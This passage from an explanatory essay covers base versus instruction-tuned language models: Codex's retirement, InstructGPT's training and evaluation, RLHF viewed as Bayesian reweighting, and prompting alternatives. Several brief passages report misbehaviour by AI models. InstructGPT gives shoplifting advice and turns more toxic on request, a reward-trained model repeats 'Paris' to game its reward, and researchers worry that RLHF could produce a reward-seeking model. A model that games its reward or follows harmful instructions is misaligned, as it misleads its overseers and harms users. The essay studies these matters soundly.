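Two groups tried to count the papers affected. AI as Normal Technology's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer science papers posted since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. The newsletter called this an undercount because it left out work published elsewhere and papers still in progress, though it may also include some papers that only discussed Codex. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) put the number at 100 or more, and a footnote reports that searches for "openai-davinci-002" returned more than 150 preprints and more than 800 entries on Google Scholar. Those searches could also have found papers that used the tuned text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had not withdrawn, so about 100 is the safer estimate.

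OpenAI partly reversed its decision within about a day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company hadn't realised how much people liked Codex and would continue to support it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Logan Kilpatrick, a spokesperson, defended the original decision, saying that Codex had been free and heavily rate-limited from the beginning and was not one of the company's widely available models.

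The concession did not help developers with products to run. Researchers had to apply through a form, and AI as Normal Technology complained that nobody knew who would count as a researcher, how long approval would take or when the access would end. Research access lasted at least until summer. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure of the model on 2 June, ten weeks after the announced shutdown. OpenAI finally shut the model down on 4 January 2024, along with the original GPT-3 models.

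The protest shows that a base model had loyal users in 2023, and that some of them had tried the tuned alternatives and found them worse for their purposes. It is much weaker evidence of what those users would have paid, because Codex was free and the researchers mainly wanted a model that stayed the same. Even jkronand thought text-davinci-003 was probably a fairly close replacement, but hadn't tested it in detail because it was expensive.

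OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though a preview model may get as little as two weeks.

### Smaller replacements

One person in the Codex thread suspected that OpenAI meant to phase out free-text completion entirely so that it could put more restrictions on use. Another, who worked with the small ada model, said they would be astonished if OpenAI removed such models without a way to carry over customers' fine-tuning. Less than four months later, OpenAI announced that it would retire ada, and customers who had fine-tuned it had to do so again on another model.

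On 6 July 2023, the day GPT-4 became available to all paying API customers, OpenAI announced that it would retire the original GPT-3 base models and the older tuned models in six months. It also labelled the Completions interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release more public models on it beyond replacements for the retired ones. Applications that used a base model's plain name would switch to the replacement automatically on 4 January 2024, so a customer who had spent weeks finding the right prompt for davinci would then be sending it to a different model. Customers of text-davinci-003 had to change the model name in their software themselves.

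Customers who had fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on their own data lost the fine-tuned model and had to repeat the training on a new one. OpenAI acknowledged that this would be difficult and offered support and early access to fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

The Completions interface and the base models are easy to confuse because OpenAI announced their decline together. But the interface also served tuned models, and one of the replacements, *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*, follows instructions and works only on that interface. OpenAI reported in July that 97% of GPT use on its API went through the chat interface, but this figure measures use by interface, not by kind of model.

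OpenAI released the replacement base models on 22 August 2023, for use as they were or as a starting point for fine-tuning. Babbage-002 replaced the two smallest GPT-3 models, and davinci-002 replaced curie and davinci. Microsoft was the other company that sold davinci-002, and its catalogue page, *Davinci-002*, describes the model as smaller and faster and says customers mainly use it for fine-tuning. Davinci-002 was in some ways a better product than davinci. It cost $2 per million tokens instead of $20, was trained on text up to September 2021, and accepted about eight times as many tokens. But OpenAI's page, *davinci-002*, rates the model's intelligence as low and recommends GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for most customers.

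Code-davinci-002 had no base-model successor. OpenAI lists gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a tuned model, as the recommended replacement. In January 2024, researchers lost access to code-davinci-002, the best base model OpenAI had ever offered publicly, leaving only the two smaller base models.

OpenAI then withdrew these two models as well. On 29 August 2024 it gave two months' notice that it would stop accepting new fine-tuning on either model, which removed their main use. Versions that customers had already fine-tuned continued to work. In September 2025 it scheduled both models, along with other older models with declining use, for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and it later set 23 October 2026 for the fine-tuned versions. By November 2026 the two models were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. This is consistent with a shutdown on schedule, although the list doesn't confirm past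 shutdowns.

### Base GPT-4

OpenAI kept making base models, because every tuned model starts as one. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* counts GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 among the company's later base models, and infers that most of its other products are modifications of a few of them. This is partly guesswork, since OpenAI doesn't disclose which models were built from which. Customers could buy only the tuned versions of these later models.

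OpenAI gave a few outside researchers access to the GPT-4 base model but did not sell it to ordinary customers. Some of the researchers needed the company's permission to publish the model's output. One found the model far more intelligent than code-davinci-002, though more sensitive to flaws in a prompt.

The commercial evidence therefore has a large gap. The strong reading is about customers choosing between a base model and a tuned model of similar ability. From March 2023, OpenAI's customers were choosing between a tuned GPT-4 and an untuned GPT-3, which were also at least one generation apart. If nearly all of them chose GPT-4, the reason may have been its better pretraining rather than its tuning.

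### Other companies that sold access

Some rivals sold base models for longer than others. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, launched Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, in August 2021 to compete with GPT-3. Its successor, Jurassic-2, followed in March 2023 with base models in three sizes and tuned models in two. Cohere, a Canadian company, also offered base models alongside its tuned Command models in 2023. In March 2024, it publicly released its later flagship, Command R, only in tuned form.

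Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, opened its Claude models to business customers in March 2023 and has not offered the public a base version. Its first interface took free text, much as Completions did, but customers had to format that text as a conversation between a human and an assistant. One developer in the Codex thread had joined the Claude waiting list out of frustration with OpenAI, but would not have found a base model there either. Google described its large model PaLM in a 2022 paper, but the PaLM text model it opened to developers in 2023 was already instruction-tuned.

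In the spring of 2023, a customer who wanted an untuned model could have left OpenAI for AI21 or Cohere. But neither sold one as good as GPT-4, so switching would have meant accepting much lower quality.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep their copies whatever the developer later decides. After the Codex shutdown, AI as Normal Technology recommended open models to researchers for this reason and named BLOOM, a large base model that an international group of researchers released in 2022.

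LLaMA soon made open base models much more popular. Meta released this set of base models, with up to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers in February 2023. Somebody leaked the weights within about a week. In March a group at Stanford University tuned the smallest model to follow instructions, for less than $600, and called the result Alpaca. This supports the premise that tuning is cheap once a base model exists. Tuning was also one of the first things people did with LLaMA, which shows what many of them wanted a base model for.

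Most of the leading developers of open models still published base versions in 2025, usually next to the tuned ones.

| Developer | Release | Base version published? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phi-4, December 2024 | No |
| Google | Gemma 3, March 2025 | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, April 2025 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, April 2025 | For most sizes, but not the largest model |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Yes |
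| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Yes |
| Arcee AI | Trinity Large, January 2026 | Yes |

Developers who publish base weights generally present them as material for further training. Moonshot, for instance, recommended the base version of Kimi K2 to researchers and builders who want full control over fine-tuning, and the tuned version for chat and agent tasks. Microsoft's catalogue gave davinci-002 much the same role as Kimi K2's base version. The continued supply of open base models is therefore good evidence that people value them for further training, but rather weak evidence that anyone prefers them untuned.

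The term "base model" has also become looser. Developers now often include question-and-answer text and worked solutions in the later stages of pretraining, so a recent base model may follow instructions quite well without separate tuning. Arcee responded by also publishing TrueBase, an earlier version of Trinity Large trained without instruction data, for people who want to study what pretraining alone produces.

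The two exceptions come from companies that had once been more open with base models. Microsoft published Phi-2 as a base model in December 2023, but released Phi-3 and Phi-4 only as tuned models. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, only as a pair of models trained to reason and use tools. In its safety documents, OpenAI worried that attackers could train away the model's refusals and that it would be unable to revoke access. A base model has no trained refusals to remove, which would be a reason to withhold it, though OpenAI was discussing open weights in general. About a week after the release, Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell University, published a version of the smaller gpt-oss model that he had trained to continue ordinary web text again by making a small change to its parameters. His version behaves much like a base model, but it is the tuned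 model with further training, and OpenAI has not released the original base model.

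## The InstructGPT experiment

From March 2023, OpenAI's customers could compare its best tuned models only with base models from an earlier generation, so their choices are weak evidence about the effect of tuning. The InstructGPT experiment is a better test. OpenAI made close relatives of the InstructGPT models its defaults in January 2022. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters) and had people compare the results with GPT-3 on the same prompts. They also repeated the comparison with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt, which tests whether prompting directs a base model's abilities about as well as tuning does.

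### Three stages of training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labelers, through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale. Candidates first had to flag sensitive passages, rank model outputs and write answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI favoured people who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Of the 19 labelers who answered a later survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

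For the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They had also written almost nine-tenths of the prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 on this material sixteen times over. After the first pass the model was already getting worse at predicting answers it had not seen, yet further passes improved both its reward-model scores and people's ratings. So even in the stage that consists entirely of predicting human text, the best predictor of what a labeler would write was not the model people liked best. (The usual measure of prediction punishes overconfidence heavily, and the extra passes may have done little worse than make the model too sure of itself.)

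For the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers used these to train the reward model, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 whose last layer they replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Training minimises this loss:

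```
loss(θ) = − 1/(number of pairs) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]
```

Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters, x for a prompt, y_w for the answer a labeler preferred and y_l for the answer the labeler rejected. The reward model's scores for the two answers are r_θ(x, y_w) and r_θ(x, y_l), and E is an average over the labelers' comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeler will prefer the first answer, which is 50% for a difference of 0, 73% for 1 and 88% for 2. If two scores differ by 2, the loss on that pair is 0.13 when the labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 when the labeler prefers the lower-scoring one. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the researchers could add a constant to every score to make the labelers' own answers average zero.

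For the third stage they used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model's parameters to increase this quantity:

```
objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ]  +  γ E[ log π_RL(x′) ]
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ | The parameters of the model in training |
| x, y | A customer's prompt and the answer the model writes to it |
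| r_θ(x, y) | The reward model's score for that answer |
| π_RL(y\|x) | The probability that the model in training gives to the answer |
| π_SFT(y\|x) | The probability that the starting model gave to it |
| β | The price of moving away from the starting model, set at 0.02 |
| x′ | A passage from GPT-3's pretraining data |
| γ | The weight on continuing to predict such passages, set at 27.8 |
| E | An average, first over prompts and the model's own answers, then over pretraining passages |

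The starting model was GPT-3 after two passes of training on the labelers' answers, with some pretraining text mixed in. The term with β penalises the model for moving away from this starting model. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was, the penalty is 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.05, which is small beside reward differences of 1 or 2. The average penalty is β times the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The term with γ continues to train the model on ordinary next-token prediction.

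Training InstructGPT took far less computing than pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs a million billion calculations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and training the largest InstructGPT took 60, or about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. These figures exclude the labelers' pay, but the researchers put the total cost, including data and experimental runs, at a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

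### What the labelers preferred

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4 points).

Labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The cost of running a model rises roughly in line with its size, so a company could have served the small model for perhaps a hundredth of the cost and given customers answers they liked better. The small model did more of what people asked, but it was less capable. With worked examples, it scored 24 on DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in short passages, while the large GPT-3 scored 35.

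The two results for the largest models can be compared on the Elo scale used in chess. Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each competitor has a fixed strength and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength. The reward model's loss makes the same assumption about answers. If one side wins a share p of the time, it leads by 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) Elo points. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 301 points, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt to about 156, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap. If the assumption holds, labelers would have preferred the prompted GPT-3 to the plain one about 70% of the time.

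"Half" is a loose estimate because of the margins of error. At the extremes of both ranges, the prompt could have closed as little as a quarter of the gap or almost two-thirds of it. Even the highest figure leaves the tuned model clearly ahead, which counts against the strong reading. But two researchers spent only an hour each looking for the prompt, which counts slightly in that reading's favour.

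The choice of training examples also mattered. The researchers trained two more copies of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. People rated these copies about as highly as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and lower than the model trained only on the labelers' 13,000 answers. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the mix of tasks. Academic collections lean towards classification and question answering because a computer can mark the results. OpenAI could see from its customers' prompts that these tasks made up only about 18% of what they wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

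### Was the comparison fair to GPT-3?

Most of the test prompts came from people trying earlier instruction-tuned models in the Playground, who typed instructions. The researchers acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these were unfinished documents, such as a numbered list of baby names with two filled in and the third left blank. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

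This check is better evidence against the strong reading than the headline figures, because customers had designed these prompts for a base model. But all the prompts came from the Playground, so the check leaves out developers of finished products, who might have spent weeks perfecting one prompt and were the most likely to get good work from GPT-3. Some of the Playground prompts probably had no clear purpose, since the paper's invented but realistic examples include one that repeats "I like to play Call of Duty" four times.

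In the main comparison, the researchers placed the same general-purpose few-shot prompt before every customer's prompt. Two people competed to write it, each submitting their two best attempts, and the researchers chose the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. That was a reasonable way to choose, because the reward model predicts the labelers' judgement. But they chose from only four candidates, and a customer with one task could have supplied examples of that task. A customer who prompted GPT-3 with care would probably have seen it lose less than 71% of the time.

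Another concern is that the labelers who judged the model had also produced its training data. Ouyang and colleagues brought in a second group who had produced none, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labelers at a time. These models predicted those labelers' choices 72% of the time and the remaining fifth's choices 70% of the time. InstructGPT had evidently not just learned the quirks of a few individuals. However, the second group came from the same two suppliers, so it was not a representative sample of the public or of OpenAI's customers.

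Two labelers who compared the same answers agreed about 73% of the time, or 77% in the second group. This disagreement makes the gap between the models look smaller than it was. If one answer in each pair really is better and every labeler spots it equally often, 73% agreement means that each labeler picks the better answer about 84% of the time. A model with the better answer to every prompt would then win only 84% of comparisons. InstructGPT's 85% against plain GPT-3 would be about as high as the score could go, and its 71% against the prompted version would mean that it had the better answer to about four prompts in five. The assumption is crude, because people agree more readily when one answer is plainly bad, but it is clear enough that disagreement shrinks the measured gap.

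Perhaps the most serious problem is that the labelers were not the users. They had to guess what a user wanted without knowing who had sent the prompt or why. Their instructions for the final evaluation told them to settle doubtful cases by asking which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant". That standard is sensible for an assistant, but it is also the one that makes a base model look worst. A novelist who wanted the next page of a draft might have judged differently. The labelers had also put helpfulness first during training, but OpenAI told them in the final evaluation that truth and harmlessness usually mattered more. This mismatch probably worked against InstructGPT.

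### Facts, toxicity and bias

Some tasks, such as summarising an article, require the model to use only what is in the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The figures combine all three model sizes, so they don't show how the largest models compared.

The evidence on general truthfulness is less consistent. The researchers tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. They write in the paper's introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the detailed results they describe the improvements as "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated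 the gains.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue passages, some of them offensive, and scored the output with an automatic tool called Perspective. They ran the test with no instruction, with a request to be polite and respectful, and with a request for maximally biased and offensive language. The table gives the largest models' average toxicity scores, where lower is better.

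| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without instructions about tone, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. It became less toxic when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be abusive, whereas GPT-3 responded only weakly to either instruction. Tuning had made the model follow instructions more closely, including harmful ones. In another test, the prompt was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical advice. The researchers left refusals for future work, and OpenAI later trained its models to refuse such requests.

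InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 in social bias. The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and an unbiased model should find both equally likely. The score is entropy, which is 1 when a model has no preference and 0 when it is certain. On one set of pairs, CrowS-Pairs, the largest models scored almost the same, 0.410 for GPT-3 and 0.413 for InstructGPT. When the models were instructed to use respectful language, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.243 and GPT-3's to 0.362. Instructions seemed to make the tuned model more certain of its choices, whether or not those choices were stereotypes.

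### The alignment tax

Tuning also made the model worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an *alignment tax*, the performance a developer gives up to make a model behave as people want. They worried about it because, as OpenAI explained in its announcement, customers are less likely to adopt a model that has become worse at tasks they care about. A large alignment tax would have given some customers a reason to keep buying base models.

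The table shows scores for the largest models on four public tests, without worked examples (zero-shot) and with them (few-shot). For "RLHF alone", the researchers set γ to zero, so the last stage of training used no pretraining text.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
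| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage) | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | Few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF alone lowered every score in the table, in several cases by about a third or more. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and labelers liked the two versions about equally. But without examples in the prompt, InstructGPT's score on DROP was still little more than half of GPT-3's.

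Reinforcement learning was not the only cause. The model that had been through supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.8 on DROP without examples, about as low as InstructGPT. With four worked passages in the prompt, InstructGPT came within two points of GPT-3, so most of the ability was still there. Part of the loss may even be a matter of style. These tests compare an output with a short reference answer, and a model that has learned to reply in full sentences will match it less closely. The tax was also uneven. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, InstructGPT scored 67% without examples and GPT-3 scored 56%. (One small reason for caution is that the paper's table gives identical scores for two different summarising tests at every model size, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying mistake.)

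The researchers tried a simpler remedy on the smallest model, raising β to hold it closer to its starting point. Even at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the performance losses on DROP and SQuADv2 remained, and the reward fell sharply. To keep the model good at tasks that depend on predicting ordinary text, they had to keep training it to predict such text.

### RLHF as reweighting

Some of InstructGPT's mistakes look as if tuning had only partly turned a text predictor into an assistant. One prompt was a request for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, which broke off just before the baking instructions. GPT-3 added the missing line about baking for 20 to 25 minutes but didn't write a list. InstructGPT added nearly the same line before writing the list. When asked in Swedish for the story about the time-travelling frog, InstructGPT told it in English but kept calling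 the frog "the groda".

There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. Leave out the pretraining term and consider a single prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and π(y) for the tuned model's probability. RLHF then tries to maximise

```
J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)  −  β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )
```

where both sums run over all possible answers. Now define a new set of probabilities:

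```
π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z
```

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If one puts this in place of r(y) in the first formula, the terms with π₀ cancel:

```
J(π) = β log Z  −  β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) )
```

Training cannot change the first term. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between the tuned model and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. J is therefore greatest when π equals π*, so the best result this training can produce is the starting model with every answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. Dymetman (2026) proves the result this way in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces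 Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with calculus.

Suppose that the starting model has only two possible answers to a request for a frog story. It writes the story with probability 0.1 and produces more writing exercises with probability 0.9. The reward model scores the story 2 points higher. If β is 0.5, the odds of the story are multiplied by exp(2/0.5), or about 55. They go from 1 to 9 against to about 6 to 1 in favour, which is a probability of 0.86. The result depends heavily on β:

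| β | The odds of the story grow by a factor of | New probability of the story |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 0.997 |

Two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, and an answer that the starting model would almost never give needs a very large reward to become likely. This fits the premise that tuning mostly directs abilities the model already has.

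Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Here the starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the revised belief. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, so π* is exactly the probability of each text *given that it is inoffensive*. The tuned model is the original predictor with one more piece of information, which is what Hubinger and colleagues meant by conditioning.

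The Bayesian view also explains the purpose of the penalty. Without it, the model maximizes its reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. A forum version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, shows a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Many different sentences would have qualified, and repeating the word added no reward, but the model repeated it as often as it could. Korbak and colleagues argued that staying close to a target distribution matters more than seeking reward. Seeking reward without the penalty ruins a language model, while methods that only match a target distribution work about as well as RLHF, even though they aren't reinforcement learning.

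### When the Bayesian reading fails

InstructGPT's training seems to give labelers' preferences more weight than careful Bayesian updating would. In the reward model, a lead of r means that a labeler is e^r times as likely to prefer the answer as to reject it. With β at 1, training would multiply the answer's odds against its rival by e^r. With β at 0.02, it multiplies them by e^(50r), as if fifty labelers had independently agreed. An answer ahead by 0.1, which a labeler would prefer only 52% of the time, has its odds multiplied by about 148. People nonetheless gave the highest ratings to models trained with β at about 0.01 or 0.02, which were far more one-sided than any single comparison would justify, and poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2.

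InstructGPT probably never reached that extreme, because the formula describes a perfect optimisation run to completion, and the researchers stopped after 256,000 answers. Stopping early limits drift much as a penalty does. Hubinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and others in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's scores for a given amount of drift but did not improve true quality. The pretraining term moves InstructGPT further from the simple formula. Its prior was also a model already fine-tuned on labelers' answers, so even a perfect update would have conditioned a predictor of what labelers write rather than a predictor of the web.

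A real network may also be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case training can only approximate it. Dymetman illustrates the danger with five possible answers, of which a checker accepts three. The base model gives the correct ones probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. Conditioning on a correct answer would double these to 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect model keeps close to these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single correct answer and is wrong 2% of the time. When β is small enough, the objective favours the second model, because accuracy then far outweighs resemblance to the base model. Developers who keep lowering β to improve accuracy may get a model that repeats a few safe answers instead of the conditioned predictor. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, weak penalties tend to produce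 a target that is itself concentrated on few answers, so even perfect training would not restore the variety. Some developers now drop the penalty altogether, and the derivation then no longer applies.

It is also easy to read too much into the formula, because anyone who chooses the reward after training can describe practically any tuned model as a reweighted base model by setting r(y) equal to β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). But InstructGPT's reward came from the labelers' rankings before the last stage of training began, so the formula gives a testable prediction of the model's output. Ouyang and colleagues had no reason to test this prediction and report no such test.

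Even a successful test would show only how often each answer appears, and a model pursuing a high score could give the same answers as a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues thought Korbak's result would be an effective safeguard if it held in practice, but saw a reason training might favour a model that pursues a high score. A prompt supplies the model's condition, whereas a model tuned by RLHF has to store the condition in its parameters. If the condition is complicated, a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward might take less space. Among other remedies, they suggested mixing pretraining with RLHF so that the model must remain a general predictor. InstructGPT's training already did this, for the sake of its test scores.

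Readers of the forum version raised more basic objections. One called the penalty an "optimisation hack" and thought a developer who wants variety should reward variety. Another argued that the best action is usually not random, so a model should settle on the answer that looks best. Korbak replied that it depends on whether one wants a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution of texts, and that staying close to human text might be valuable in itself for a system that only answers questions. InstructGPT was closer to such a system, since its task ended after one answer. A commenter pointed out that the equivalence becomes less simple when a model queries a search engine or holds a conversation, because what it should do next depends on what comes back.

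## Can prompting or sampling replace tuning?

Two people spent an hour each on the few-shot prompt that closed roughly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Researchers have since written better prompts, started from stronger base models and sampled many answers to each problem. Their experiments test the two most important premises of the strong reading, that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability and that prompts direct this ability about as well as tuning does.

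### The same prompts for every model

To compare prominent language models under equal conditions, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University ran 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 sets of tasks, a collection known as HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). The prompts normally contained five worked examples, the same ones for every model.

OpenAI's tuned text-davinci-002 came first on the main tasks for accuracy, fairness and robustness to changes such as typing errors. A tuned Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters was in the top three on all three measures, although one of its untuned rivals was ten times as large. Liang and colleagues concluded that tuning brings broad advantages.

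However, the tuned models did not share a base with most of the models they beat. Text-davinci-002 came from code-davinci-002, which was a better base model than davinci. On the reasoning tasks for which HELM has scores for both, code-davinci-002 beat its tuned version. It solved 52.1% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 35.0% for text-davinci-002, and no other model got above 16%. On logic puzzles in ordinary English, it scored 72.7% to text-davinci-002's 65.1%. Anyone who could supply five worked examples of a mathematics problem got better results from OpenAI's free base model than from the tuned one it charged for. This helps to explain why researchers protested when OpenAI withdrew the base model.

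In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that tuned models tended to be better at reasoning, which seems to contradict this, but those models may have reasoned better because they had better bases. The study reanalysed HELM's scores for 29 models and found three groups of tasks on which the same models do well, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the prediction of ordinary text). Tuning had a correlation of 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling. Only eight of the 29 models were tuned, and code-davinci-002 was not in the sample.

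HELM also shows how much a base model's score can depend on the layout of the prompt. In one test, a model has to choose the sensible ending for a short passage. Meta's base model OPT got 79.1% right when the software gave it each ending in a separate prompt, and 30.2% when a single prompt listed all the endings, as in a multiple-choice exam. Liang and colleagues used simple, generic prompts because they wanted to encourage models that respond to plain language, so HELM did not show base models at their best.

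### A thousand examples

If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability, a little tuning should be enough to make a good assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this by training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

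Crowd workers compared LIMA with commercial assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003. The assistants had different base models, but LIMA still did well for so little tuning. Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while tuning teaches it which format to use when responding to people.

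LIMA supports the first premise but not the second, because it is a tuned model. Its training examples contain about 750,000 tokens, more than 360 times what could fit in a LLaMA prompt.

Later work found limits to the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one tuned on LIMA's examples and others on 1,000 mathematics problems or 1,000 multi-step questions. The specialised copies did far better at their own tasks. They may have improved because worked solutions also teach the format of writing out the steps, so the result does not prove that the models learned to reason during tuning. But it does show that tuning on a thousand examples of good conversation leaves a lot of the model's ability unused.

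### Three examples in a prompt

A bolder claim is that an assistant needs no tuning at all. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 prompts. For each token, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens it ranked lower concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

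The 7.8% rate of disagreement may understate the effect of tuning, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written. In a 200-token answer, that rate means about 16 places where the base model would probably have written something else. Any of them could have changed the rest of the answer, and in a calculation a single wrong digit is enough to make the result wrong.

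Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same style with a prompt they called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three fixed examples, 1,011 tokens in all. The examples ask about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The sample answers are friendly and orderly, with numbered points and a short summary, and the last one steers the user towards something more constructive.

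GPT-4 gave the models' answers to 800 ordinary prompts scores from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factuality. ChatGPT scored the safety of their answers to 200 harmful prompts. The table gives the average scores. "Template" means a prompt that marks where the question ends and the answer begins but contains no examples.

| Base model | With a template | With URIAL | Tuned version |
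|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

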